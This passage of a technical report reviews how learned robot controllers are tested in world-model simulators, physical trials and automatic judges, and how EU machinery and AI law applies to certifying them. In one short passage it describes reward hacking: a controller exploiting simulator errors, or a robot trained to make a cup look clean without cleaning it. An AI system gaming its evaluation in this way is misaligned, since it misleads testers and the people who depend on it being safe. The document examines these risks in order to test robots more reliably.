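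Neither measure penalises the simulation for overestimating failure rates by an average of 30 percentage points. A laboratory that used the simulation to choose a controller would correctly choose A, but would expect A to fail in half of its attempts when it fails in a fifth.

Both measures are also easy to over-interpret when there are few controllers. Yang and colleagues compared their results for four controllers with RoboArena, a ranking based on trials with physical robots, and found the same order. Four controllers in random order would match by chance about one time in 24. The Pearson correlation was only 0.68, but RoboArena uses Elo scores, as chess does, and there is no reason to expect these to rise linearly with success rates.

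In 2020 Kadian and colleagues examined whether the performance of navigating robots in a simulator predicted their performance in a real room. Gao and colleagues report that SIMPLER, a 2024 simulator for robot arms, reached an average correlation of 0.924 between simulated and real performance, and a rank violation of 0.056, with six controller versions. An easier check, which measured how closely each controller's outputs matched recorded demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.308. One weakness of that check is that a robot's small errors lead it into situations that the recordings do not contain.

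### Google DeepMind's Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, which Google DeepMind published in December 2025, compares a world model's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials. The world model is a version of Veo 2, a general video generator, trained further on recordings of robots. It takes the current images from a robot's four cameras and a series of planned positions, and generates matching video for all four cameras. The controller then uses the new images to choose its next movements.

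The team tested eight versions of a vision-language-action model on a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes into a compartment of a box and a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions had typing errors or were in another language. People scored each eight-second video as a success or a failure.

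The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones but were lower. A likely reason is that the generated video is least reliable when the gripper touches an object, especially a small one, and a grasp that goes wrong in the video usually makes the task fail. Gao and colleagues report that Ctrl-World, a different world model, also underestimates success because of errors in contact and motion.

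This is good but narrow evidence for ranking. All eight controllers were versions of one model, and the company that made them also built the world model. A certification laboratory would have to compare robots from different manufacturers, whose controllers might fail in ways that the world model reproduces less well.

The team also tested changed conditions by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. An image editor made each change in the overhead camera's view, and a second version of Veo filled in the other three views to match. The team then set up equivalent scenes with a real robot.

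For the controller that did best in ordinary conditions, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation across the kinds of change was 0.86 and the rank violation was 0.06. But four points are too few to establish a correlation, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.58 to 1.00. Adding the unedited scenes as a fifth point would narrow it to about −0.09 to 0.99, which still includes zero.

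Results from the physics simulator give some independent support for using simulation to identify which changes matter. In two simple tasks, Yang and colleagues found that their best controller succeeded at least 85% of the time when they changed the lighting, background or table texture, but only 60% when they moved the robot's wrist camera. Liao and colleagues had also found that camera viewpoint mattered in physical trials of a related controller.

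The videos can also show why a controller fails. In one video, a robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl moved towards a banana instead, which was more familiar. The researchers found that many failures with unfamiliar objects were of this kind. An engineer who knew only that the success rate had fallen might have tried to improve the robot's grip, when the problem was its choice of object.

### Searching for unsafe behaviour

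The Veo team also used their world model to look for harmful behaviour in scenes where the danger depended on what the robot did next. They left out requests such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a filter could refuse those without running the controller.

Each scene had to contain a hazard, and the request had to be impossible to judge without seeing the image. "Pick up the bottle" is harmless if the only bottle on the table contains water, but not if there is also a bottle that the robot should leave alone. Other scenes had an unsafe place to put something down, an object such as a knife that the robot had to hold in a particular way, or a person within reach. An AI model discarded scenes that did not meet these requirements.

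In one generated video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way to the block. In another, it was told to close a laptop and closed it on a pair of scissors, which could break the screen. When the researchers set up both scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

This is a promising way to find harms that speed and force limits might miss, as with the hot pan. The search would also be easy to repeat with a different object on the keyboard.

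But two confirmed examples do not show how reliable the search is. The paper gives neither the share of predicted accidents that happened on the real robot nor the share of real accidents that the world model missed. A laboratory could measure the first by staging every predicted accident with props. To estimate the second, it would also have to stage a random sample of the scenes that the model predicted would be safe. If it staged 60 of them and the robot behaved safely in all 60, the robot could still behave unsafely in up to about 5% of such scenes, by the rule of three.

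The researchers deliberately filled the scenes with hazards, so estimating an accident rate for homes would also require knowing how often such hazards occur there, for example how often someone asks a robot to close a laptop that has scissors on it.

ASIMOV, a related set of tests, measures whether AI models can recognise hazards. It uses real-world scenes and hospital injury reports, and a later version, ASIMOV-2.0, adds videos and questions about physical constraints. This is one of the few ways injury records already contribute to robot testing. A hospital report of a scald can become a test question even if no robot was involved.

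In the ASIMOV tests, a model responds to text, an image or a video but does not move a robot. It might correctly answer that closing a laptop on a pair of scissors is a bad idea, yet a controller built on the same model might still close the laptop. A wrong answer is therefore more informative than a right one, since a robot is unlikely to reliably avoid a hazard that its underlying model cannot recognise.

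### Whether simulated robots fail in the same way

A world model can predict a robot's success rate correctly but mispredict how the robot fails. Suppose a robot drops the cup in 30% of its real runs, but reaches for the wrong cup in 30% of the generated videos. The success rates match, but an engineer who relied on the videos would try to fix the wrong problem.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tested seven world models for this kind of error. It distinguished planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object or closing a cabinet before putting anything in it, from execution failures, such as missing a grasp or dropping something. For each controller, it compared how often each type occurred in the world model and in a reference environment. For example, if planning failures occurred in 10% of reference runs and 30% of world-model runs, and execution failures occurred in 40%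 of reference runs and 20% of world-model runs, the average error would be 20 percentage points.

Most of the reference runs took place in other simulators. Only the runs with the G1, a humanoid made by Unitree, used a physical robot:

| Reference | Tasks | Controllers per task | Average error in failure types | Same error between repeated reference runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin (simulator) | 20 | 5 | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
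| LIBERO (simulator) | 10 | 3 | 27.1 to 38.1 points | 4.5 points |
| G1 (physical robot) | 2 | 4 | 9.2 to 23.6 points | Not measured |

The often-quoted errors of 15.9 to 33.5 points measure how much the world models differed from RoboTwin, which itself only approximates reality. They are far larger than chance would explain, since repeating the RoboTwin runs changed the figures by only about 6 points.

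The world models' errors were somewhat smaller when compared with physical results. Zhang and colleagues compared six of the models with 400 physical runs in which the G1 swept rubbish into a dustpan or put clothes in a basket. The smallest error, 9.2 points, might not be much larger than the variation between two sets of physical runs, but nobody measured that variation. With only two tasks, it is also unclear whether the errors were smaller because the robot was physical or because of the tasks chosen.

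The world models were also poor at predicting when in a task a controller would fail. In a RoboTwin task that involved arranging blocks by size, one controller failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing it in 16%. In videos from a world model called DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who trusted the videos would have worked on placing, although grasping was the main problem.

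The world models did not even rank controllers reliably. Within each RoboTwin task, the correlation between predicted and reference success rates averaged 0.60 for the best world model and between −0.31 and 0.26 for the other six. Repeated reference runs had a correlation of 0.94. Google DeepMind's better result may be due to a better world model, more suitable training data, or combining results from several tasks, which evens out errors in individual ones.

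### Small changes that make a robot fail

For certification, it matters most whether a simulation reveals where a robot stops working reliably. Zhang and colleagues looked for such boundaries in the two simulators, but not on the G1. They moved, turned or resized one object in steps and ran the controller ten times at each step. Two neighbouring steps became a candidate pair if their success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 pairs in each simulator, ran the controller again with new random settings to confirm the difference, and then ran it ten times at each step in every world model.

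In one pair, the robot had to adjust a bottle. Its success rate fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers turned the bottle a further 20 degrees. Four of the seven world models predicted a higher success rate after the turn, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

Across the 60 RoboTwin pairs and seven world models, 400 of the 420 predictions (95.2%) understated the change in success rate. The predictions are not independent, because all seven world models used the same pairs. The researchers also chose places where the success rate changed sharply, so an inaccurate prediction was much more likely to be too small than too large. The share would probably be lower in ordinary scenes.

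The predicted change was wrong by 46 to 72 percentage points on average, depending on the world model and on whether the researchers had altered the object's position, angle or size. The best world model for each alteration got the direction of the change right in 69% of cases for position, 59% for angle and 76% for size, counting a prediction of no change as wrong.

A world model that underestimates success can still mislead a tester. In one LIBERO task, a change reduced the success rate in the real simulator from 100% to 70%, but three world models predicted 0% both before and after the change. If a simulated robot always fails, a tester can't use it to find out which conditions are dangerous. Where a world model wrongly predicts an improvement, as with the bottle, it could lead a tester to skip the condition in which the robot fails.

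Training data may be part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues adapted every world model using expert demonstrations, which rarely include dropped objects. A model trained on few videos of failed grasps has little basis for generating one.

### A correlation of 0.983

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, tried to solve this problem by training a world model on failures that nobody had filmed. They took movements from successful recordings and altered them, for example by opening the gripper too early. The world model then generated several videos of what would happen next. One automatic judge scored whether the robot in the video made the altered movement, and another scored whether the result was physically plausible. The researchers then trained the model to produce more videos like the high-scoring ones. After this training, a cup that the robot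 released in a generated video fell, whereas before it could stay hanging in the air.

The results published in October 2026 are the strongest in this group. They cover six controllers from RoboArena, with 90 physical sessions for each. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983 (95% interval about 0.84 to 1.00), and the average error was 2.41 percentage points. The rank violation was 0.002, entirely from a tie between two controllers whose real results differed by a single session.

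However, the test seems to have been easier than the others. Tu and colleagues gave the world model the first image of each session and the controller's sequence of movements. The controller apparently did not receive the generated images. If the movements came from the physical sessions, they already contained much of the information about whether the robot succeeded. For example, if the real gripper closed 3 cm to the left of a cup, it would do the same in the video, and the world model only had to show that it missed.

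The small error also points to this explanation. If a controller succeeds half the time, two independent sets of 90 physical trials will typically differ by about 6 percentage points through chance alone. A world model that agrees with the physical trials to within 2.4 points is probably reproducing those particular sessions. That is a considerable achievement, but it is different from predicting new sessions. It also wouldn't save much work, because a laboratory that has recorded the movements on a real robot has already done the physical trials.

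A more demanding version of the experiment would let each controller respond to the generated images, as in the Veo study, and compare the results with those of later physical sessions. A correlation that stayed close to 0.98 would be strong evidence that the world model could replace some physical trials.

### Which predictions the tests support

The case for simulated tests is strongest for ranking controllers. SIMPLER, RoboLab and the Veo study each put a handful of controllers in roughly the right order, and a manufacturer with eight versions of the same software could reasonably use such a test to decide which two to try on a real robot. But the RoboTwin results show that a world model can rank controllers badly. Gao and colleagues warn that agreement between simulated and physical rankings holds only for the controllers and measures that researchers have tested. Such agreement does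 not show that a simulator can predict individual runs or rank an unfamiliar family of controllers. A laboratory would have to check its simulator against physical trials of similar robots before relying on it for a new one.

Simulated tests do not yet support estimates of failure rates. The Veo predictions were consistently too low. Even an average error of 2.41 percentage points, much smaller than RoboART's, is far too large for estimating rates of rare injuries. SureSim can correct for a simulator's errors, but only by combining many simulated runs with a smaller number of physical ones.

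Simulated tests can reveal kinds of failure, as in the example of the scissors on the laptop, if somebody repeats the dangerous scene with a real robot. They are much less useful for showing that a robot will not fail in a particular way, or for finding which failure is most common. A certification laboratory could decide to run a physical test because of a generated video, but it should not use one to justify skipping the test.

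Manufacturers may also train controllers inside world models, which would make those models less suitable as tests. A controller could learn movements that work only because of an error in the generated video, such as a cup that sticks to the gripper. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that a robot trained to satisfy an automatic judge might learn to make a cup look clean without cleaning it. A laboratory should therefore use a world model and a judge that the manufacturer has not trained with, just as it should keep its altered test objects secret.

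## Repeated trials on physical robots

A trial on a physical robot avoids a simulator's errors, but the result can depend heavily on the equipment's layout. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested a robot arm that moved objects between two bins. One controller's completion rate differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether a camera and a bin were on the same side or opposite sides, which was more than the gap between the two best controllers. A laboratory with a single test table can't tell the controller's effect on a score from the table's.

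One remedy is to repeat the trials in many places, with many objects, and to have them run by people who don't know which controller they are testing.

### Blind comparisons in pairs

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised trials of this kind at seven universities, using seven controllers and the same model of robot arm. An evaluator sets up any scene and writes an instruction for the robot. A central server picks two controllers at random without revealing which they are. The evaluator runs one, puts the objects back where they were and runs the other, then scores each controller's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice.

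A standard way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each controller a strength *θ*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*_A − *θ*_B))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the results. If A's strength is 1 higher than B's, A should win 73% of their comparisons. If B's strength is also 1 higher than C's, A should beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to allow for the difficulty of each task, because seeing two controllers fail at an impossible task doesn't help to rank them.

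To check the ranking, after each of the 612 comparisons the evaluators ran the other five controllers on the same task, bringing the total to 4,284 runs. They then ranked the controllers by average progress across all the runs and used this as a reference. The ranking from the paired comparisons matched the reference better than the ranking from a conventional test, in which each controller made 44 runs on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

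However, this check favours the paired method. The reference ranking used the same tasks and evaluators as the paired runs and included all 1,224 of them, whereas the conventional test used other tasks. A harder check would compare a ranking from some sites with results from other sites.

### Comparing one group of sites with another

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether rankings of robot controllers hold across sites, using 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They repeatedly split the sites at random into two groups and ranked the controllers separately in each. For two types of robot, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 85% of the pairs of controllers, where random rankings would agree on 50%. For the SO-101, a low-cost arm, the rankings agreed on only 59%.

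A random sample of about 1,100 comparisons put 90% of the pairs in the same order as the full data. Reaching 95% took about 4,800, but this isn't very informative because it is most of the full set. Choosing the most uncertain pairs instead of random ones cut the number needed for 90% agreement to between 400 and 500.

The trials were blind but not fully independent. Several of the researchers also built one of the controllers, MolmoAct2, which did best of the five vision-language-action models in all six task categories. The versions of the controllers tested on two of the robots had all been trained on data released with MolmoAct2. This may have given MolmoAct2 an advantage even though the controllers' names were hidden.

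Nguyen and colleagues also ran a conventional test. They trained each of the five models on 100 demonstrations of every task, recorded at the test site, and then ran each model 25 times per task. On a Franka research arm, π0.5, a successor to the π0 model, came last of the five on unfamiliar tasks and first on the rehearsed ones. Across three types of robot, the two tests ranked 4, 3 and 6 of the 10 pairs of models in the same order, about what chance would produce. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two tests used different tasks and differently trained versions of the models. But a laboratory that tested only rehearsed tasks would have had no good reason to expect the same ranking on unfamiliar ones.

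π0.5 completed 84% of its runs on the rehearsed Franka tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks no controller succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. Success fell from 30.7% on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise an 84% success rate for a robot that would usually fail at tasks it had not rehearsed.

General-purpose AI models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as the specialised ones on unfamiliar tasks. They made more progress in 394 of 901 comparisons and less in 265. The G1 humanoid was the least successful robot. Even after training on the tasks, none of the five controllers completed any of the G1's 625 runs.

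### What an average hides

Most robot trials report the share of attempts that succeed within a time limit. Arkhangelskiy instead recorded how long the robot took to move each item and plotted the share of items moved against time. The curve levels off below 100% because an item counted as never moved if the robot lost it outside the workspace, left it on the table or caused a safety stop while handling it.

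The items were wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. The trials compared four controllers trained on the same demonstrations, with a person steering the same arm by remote control as a reference. Software chose which controller ran next. The operator did not know which one was running and could intervene only by triggering a safety stop.

| Controller | Average time per item | Speed relative to the person | Chance of beating the person on an item | Runs ended by a safety stop |
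|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 10.0% | 7 of 165 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 9.5% | 7 of 165 |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 13.4% | 3 of 151 |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 2.7% | 22 of 118 |

The person took 10.5 seconds per item, about a seventh of the time the best controllers needed. In the average, an item counts as 240 seconds if it took longer than that or if the robot never moved it.

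Three of the controllers each rank first on a different measure. GR00T N1.6 has the lowest average time, and π0.5 leads when each type of object has equal weight, though the difference between those two could easily be due to chance. ACT, a smaller model without the others' pretraining, is the most likely to beat the person. It moved some items quickly and took very long over others, which no single average can show, so its curve starts above the other two and later drops below them.

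ACT also had the fewest safety stops, but the difference between its three in 151 runs and another model's seven in 165 could easily be due to chance. SmolVLA's rate was clearly higher than the others'. A buyer worried about safety would look at safety stops first, but most robot trials don't report them.

Small samples are another problem. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 well-known papers on learned controllers and found that they typically reported 10 to 20 trials per condition and no confidence intervals. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two success rates takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials. Comparing whole curves of success rate against time required fewer trials. With 25 to 30 runs per object, this method separated ACT from both π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, while comparing success rates at a fixed time limit could not.

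### Failure and recovery on a low-cost arm

Research arms such as the Franka move precisely, but a cheap household robot may not. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four controllers on the SO-101, an arm whose joints have some slack and do not always return to the same position. They trained each controller on 100 demonstrations per task and ran it 20 times on each of four tasks. They also counted how often the robot recovered from an error without help.

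| Controller | Successful runs, all tasks | Successful runs, colour sorting | Recoveries from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 26 |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 39 |
| ACT | 27 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 31 |

Recovery depended on the task as well as the controller. Six of π0.5's eight recoveries came while it was packing snacks into a box. In colour sorting, where the robot had to put a pink block on a plate and remove the others, the four controllers together recovered once in 39 opportunities.

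Yu and Qiu say they assigned each failed run one main cause, but the percentages they report for each controller add up to more than 200%. The figures can therefore show how often each problem occurred but not which mattered most. Unstable grasps occurred in more than 90% of every controller's failed runs. In 98% of ACT's failed runs and 46% of π0.5's, the robot carried on as though a failed step had worked, for example by moving towards the box without the snack. This error could be dangerous in a kitchen, where a robot might knock over a cup and then pour boiling water where the cup had been.

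π0.5's success rate here was 56%. On the same model of arm, with the same number of demonstrations per task, Nguyen and colleagues measured 78%. Their tasks were different, and neither figure is the controller's success rate in general.

### Correcting a simulator with a few physical trials

Physical trials are slow, so Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few of them with many simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, uses the physical trials to measure how wrong the simulator is.

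Suppose a tester tries a robot in five scenes and recreates the same five in a simulator. The robot succeeds in three of the physical trials and four of the simulated ones, so the simulator is too optimistic by 20 percentage points. In 100 further scenes that exist only in the simulator, the robot succeeds 75 times. The corrected estimate is 75% − 20% = 55%. In general,

estimate = average simulated result + average of (physical result − simulated result) in the paired scenes

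Five pairs would leave the estimate very uncertain. With more pairs, the uncertainty depends mainly on how much the differences vary between scenes. It is easy to correct a simulator whose scores are always 20 points too high, but not one that is accurate for cups and inaccurate for spoons. SureSim calculates an interval that contains the true average with a chosen probability, say 90%. A bad simulator widens the interval but doesn't lower that probability. This holds only if the tester draws the scenes at random from the range of scenes that matter.

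The simulator helps only if the differences vary less than the physical results do. When physical and simulated scores are equally variable, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them. The experiments fit that pattern:

| Controller and test | Correlation between physical and simulated scores | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion controller, varied objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
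| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

Each experiment used 60 paired evaluations. In the first, each evaluation was the average of five physical attempts with one object. Adding 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval modestly, from 18.7 to 16 percentage points.

The last two rows involve the same controller and objects. Leaving out the hardest starting position removed most of the variation that the simulator could predict, which eliminated the savings. A laboratory would not know whether its simulator was worth using until it had run the paired trials.

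The guarantee also covers only the range of scenes that the tester sampled, which here meant about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. It isn't much help with rare injuries either. If 60 paired trials caused no injuries, the 3/*n* rule would still give an upper bound of 5% on the injury rate, and simulations can't lower that bound much unless the simulator reproduces how injuries happen.

### Automatic judges of success

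Researchers increasingly use a vision-language model to judge from the recording whether a physical run succeeded, as they do with generated videos. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge labels correctly. Guessing scores 0.50 on this measure.

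The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

The score depended mostly on what the judge had to see. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on Arkhangelskiy's recordings, where success means an object ends up in the other bin, and 0.72 on the more varied recordings from Atreya and colleagues. No judge scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole. Cropping the video to the relevant part raised the best judge's average by about 2 percentage points.

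When the evidence was unclear, the judges tended to report success, which distorts the measured success rates. If a judge recognises 90% of successes but only 64% of failures (a balanced accuracy of 0.77), a robot that truly succeeds 30% of the time would appear to succeed 52% of the time, and one that truly succeeds 80% of the time would appear to succeed 79% of the time. The judge would still rank the two robots correctly, but running more trials would not correct the measured rates.

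People could instead check a random sample of the recordings and use it to correct the judge's average, as SureSim does with a simulator's average. The statistical method behind SureSim was developed for problems like this, such as using a small set of human labels to correct a computer's classification of galaxies.

### Learned controllers at work

Even trials in homes and food courts last only minutes. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), a review of care robots, reports that long deployments reveal reliability gaps and maintenance burdens that short trials rarely show. It recommends logging missed dockings, lost network connections, clock errors and the time each recovery takes.

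No one appears to have published the hours, interventions and failures of a learned controller deployed in a home, shop or warehouse together with the same system's laboratory results. The closest case comes from a factory. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Siemens trained π0.5 to put a transparent bag of accessories into a cardboard box. The team first developed the method in a mock-up at a research laboratory, then spent about two weeks at a factory in Erlangen, Germany.

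At the factory, the team began with small piles of neatly arranged bags and made the task harder in stages. The robot had to succeed in at least 70% of test runs before moving to the next stage. In the final tests it emptied bins of 30 randomly placed bags, and its success rate "did not meet expectations".

Zhu and colleagues don't state that rate, but their breakdown of the failures limits how high it could be. In one of the two hardest tests, 7.7% of the failed runs involved a poor grasp. With no more than 30 runs, that percentage is possible only if 13 or 26 of them failed, so the robot packed at most 17 of the 30 bags, or 57%. Zhu and colleagues also give no success rate for the laboratory mock-up, so nobody can calculate how much performance fell between the two places.

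In 65% of failed runs, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, which would have stopped the box from closing flat. This was the most common problem. Poor camera views caused many failures. A laboratory could have found both problems by using dense piles of jumbled bags from the start.

Physical Intelligence (2026), which makes π0 and its successors, has published results from two customers. Weave Robotics uses a robot to fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote staff step in when it struggles. Including Weave's own data in the model's initial training halved interventions per load. Ultra uses robots to pack online orders in warehouses and reports one full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes.

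The figures come from real customers' orders, so they are good evidence that the robots can do useful work. But the companies chose what to publish. They do not give total hours, say how typical that shift was, or report any injuries or collisions. Without laboratory results for the same robots, we also can't tell whether a test would have predicted these figures.

### Unfinished tasks and injuries

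Like Figure's household trials, nearly all of these trials count unfinished tasks, not injuries.

Intervention counts also combine different kinds of failure. In *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a study of industrial robots, an intervention can mean that the robot hit something, got stuck repeating a movement or made a mess it could not clear up. *Habilis-β* (2026), which tests robots in continuous runs of typically an hour, counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator stops it. A robot's intervention count could halve because it gets stuck less often, even if it hits things as often as before.

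The trials also prevent much of the harm that a safety researcher would want to measure. In Atreya and colleagues' trials, a trained evaluator who is ready to intervene tries each new controller before other sites receive it. Nguyen and colleagues let operators end any run that might damage the robot or the objects around it. They stopped testing one controller on a drawer after one run and another on a microwave door after nine, both for safety reasons. They scored the 40 cancelled runs as failures, so these count the same as harmless failures in the averages.

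Operators were right to stop those tests, and the stops are useful evidence. They could record why they stopped each run, what the robot was about to hit, how fast it was moving and whether a person was within reach. If companies such as Weave and Ultra recorded the same details when their robots are at work, along with operating hours, researchers could check whether the controllers that operators stop most often in trials also have the most collisions in use.

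## Certifying robots run by foundation models: EU law, safety cases and updates

Suppose a company plans to sell a home robot in the EU from March 2027. The robot has a wheeled base and one arm, and it loads the dishwasher, tidies rooms and fetches drinks. A vision-language-action model chooses its movements, and the company updates the model on every robot each month. Whether an outside body must assess this robot depends more on which part of it protects people than on how dangerous it is.

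### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Some of its requirements apply specifically to machines that learn. The risk assessment must include hazards the company can foresee arising as the robot's behaviour evolves after the sale. Where relevant, the robot must also tell people, in a way they can understand, what it is about to do.

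The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year. Authorities can request these records to check conformity, but researchers have no right to see them.

The company might be able to avoid the Machinery Regulation. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so the exclusion for household appliances might apply to it. According to a footnote in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), makers of radio equipment may assess its safety themselves even if they don't apply harmonised standards.

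The regulation does not define "household appliance". However, the EU listed the European version of ISO 13482 under the old machinery directive, which suggests that a robot that helps people at home is machinery. An official guide may settle the question, and IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, reported that it was due in the last quarter of 2026. The rest of this example assumes that the robot is machinery.

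### When an outside body must assess the robot

Home robots as such are not on the regulation's list of machines with a serious potential for harm, so their makers normally assess them alone. One entry in Part A of the list, where an outside body is compulsory, could change that. It covers machinery whose embedded systems have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The company's obligations therefore depend on what stops the robot from hurting people:

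| What stops the robot near a person | Must an outside body assess it? |
|---|---|
| A laser scanner and a fixed circuit, without machine learning | No |
| A learned person detector that keeps learning in the home | Yes, but only the detector |
| A learned person detector that changes only when the company updates it | Disputed |
| The vision-language-action model alone, changed only by updates | Disputed |

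The dispute is about the term "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define. Intertek (2025) asks whether it covers only systems that keep learning after they go into use, or also those that learned during training and then stayed fixed, which include the vast majority of AI systems in use. Intertek sells testing services, so the broader reading would bring it customers. A robot manufacturer could replace its own person detector every month without an outside assessment under the narrower reading, because the detector never changes by itself.

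A detector the company buys from a supplier probably needs an outside assessment on either reading. Devices that detect people are in Part B of the list, and the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, confirms that self-assessment of Part B devices depends on harmonised standards. The Commission requested standards for AI-powered safety features in January 2025 (Machinery Expert Group, 2025). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, reports that none was available by August 2026.

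Even a compulsory assessment covers only the robot's embedded learning system, according to guidance for notified bodies in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A notified body might establish that the detector recognises a crawling child in poor light, but never test whether the robot's arm leaves a kettle within the child's reach.

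These rules give the company a reason to choose the laser scanner, because it would have to pay for an outside assessment only if it used a learned detector. Extra scrutiny of learned detectors is justified, since some cars failed to brake for a dummy with reflective strips. But a learned detector could make the robot stay further away from children, which a simple scanner cannot do because it cannot tell a child from a chair.

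### How the Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is either a safety component or itself a regulated product, and if the law covering the product requires third-party assessment.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, but the Machinery Regulation will contain the technical requirements.

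| Date | What changes for machinery |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus takes effect and moves machinery out of the AI Act's main set of high-risk rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for equivalent AI requirements to apply under the Machinery Regulation |

The Commission must write these requirements in a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or national governments can block. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Before the Omnibus, the AI Act's rules for AI in products were due to apply in August 2027. A robot that goes on sale in March 2027 could now be on the market for 17 months before the new AI requirements apply.

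Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the overlap between the two laws made the requirements confusing and tangled. The Omnibus should remove much of that overlap. According to EUROGIP, it is meant to reorganise the obligations without abolishing them, but its effect will depend on what the delegated act contains.

### Why the learned controller can escape outside assessment

A robot whose learned controller is not a safety function can generally go on sale without any third-party assessment of that controller. This may seem to conflict with the AI Act, under which a component can be a safety component if its failure endangers people, even if it has another purpose. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that decides where to spray chemicals on farmland. Its maker may only want to save chemicals, but the system could endanger anyone nearby. A model that moves a robot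 arm near a child's face should qualify for the same reason. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety function but kept the clause about dangerous failures.

The controller would then meet only one of the two conditions for being high-risk. The AI Act does not itself require a third-party assessment of the robot, and if a laser scanner protects people, the Machinery Regulation lets the company do its own assessment of the robot. The controller is therefore not high-risk, even if its mistakes are dangerous. It would also be exempt from the incident reporting that the delegated act must introduce by 2028.

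The controller's status is less clear if the same robot's person detector needs assessment by an outside body. The AI Act's test is whether the product requires third-party assessment, while the Machinery Regulation requires it "in respect only of those systems". A lawyer could argue that the detector makes the controller high-risk too. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary, says that the Commission's draft already covers substantially more systems than a straightforward reading of the Act suggests. The draft dates from May 2026, before the Omnibus, so the final version may differ.

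The Commission can also add new categories to Part A of the machinery list. A category must present a serious potential risk and meet at least one further condition, such as uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology's risks. Home robots with general-purpose learned controllers plausibly meet that condition.

The Commission is supposed to consider accidents and near misses when judging how serious the risk is, and member states must send it data every five years. The next regular round is due in July 2030, by which time the company will have released about 40 versions of its model. A country with concerns can trigger an immediate assessment, but that assessment would be limited by the gaps in injury records described earlier.

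### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Operators of railways and offshore oil platforms have long written them. UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, applies the idea to autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. The maker states its claims, explains how the evidence supports them, and works through long lists of hazards and errors that the argument might have missed. An independent assessor then looks for gaps. The standard sets no fixed driving test or pass mark.

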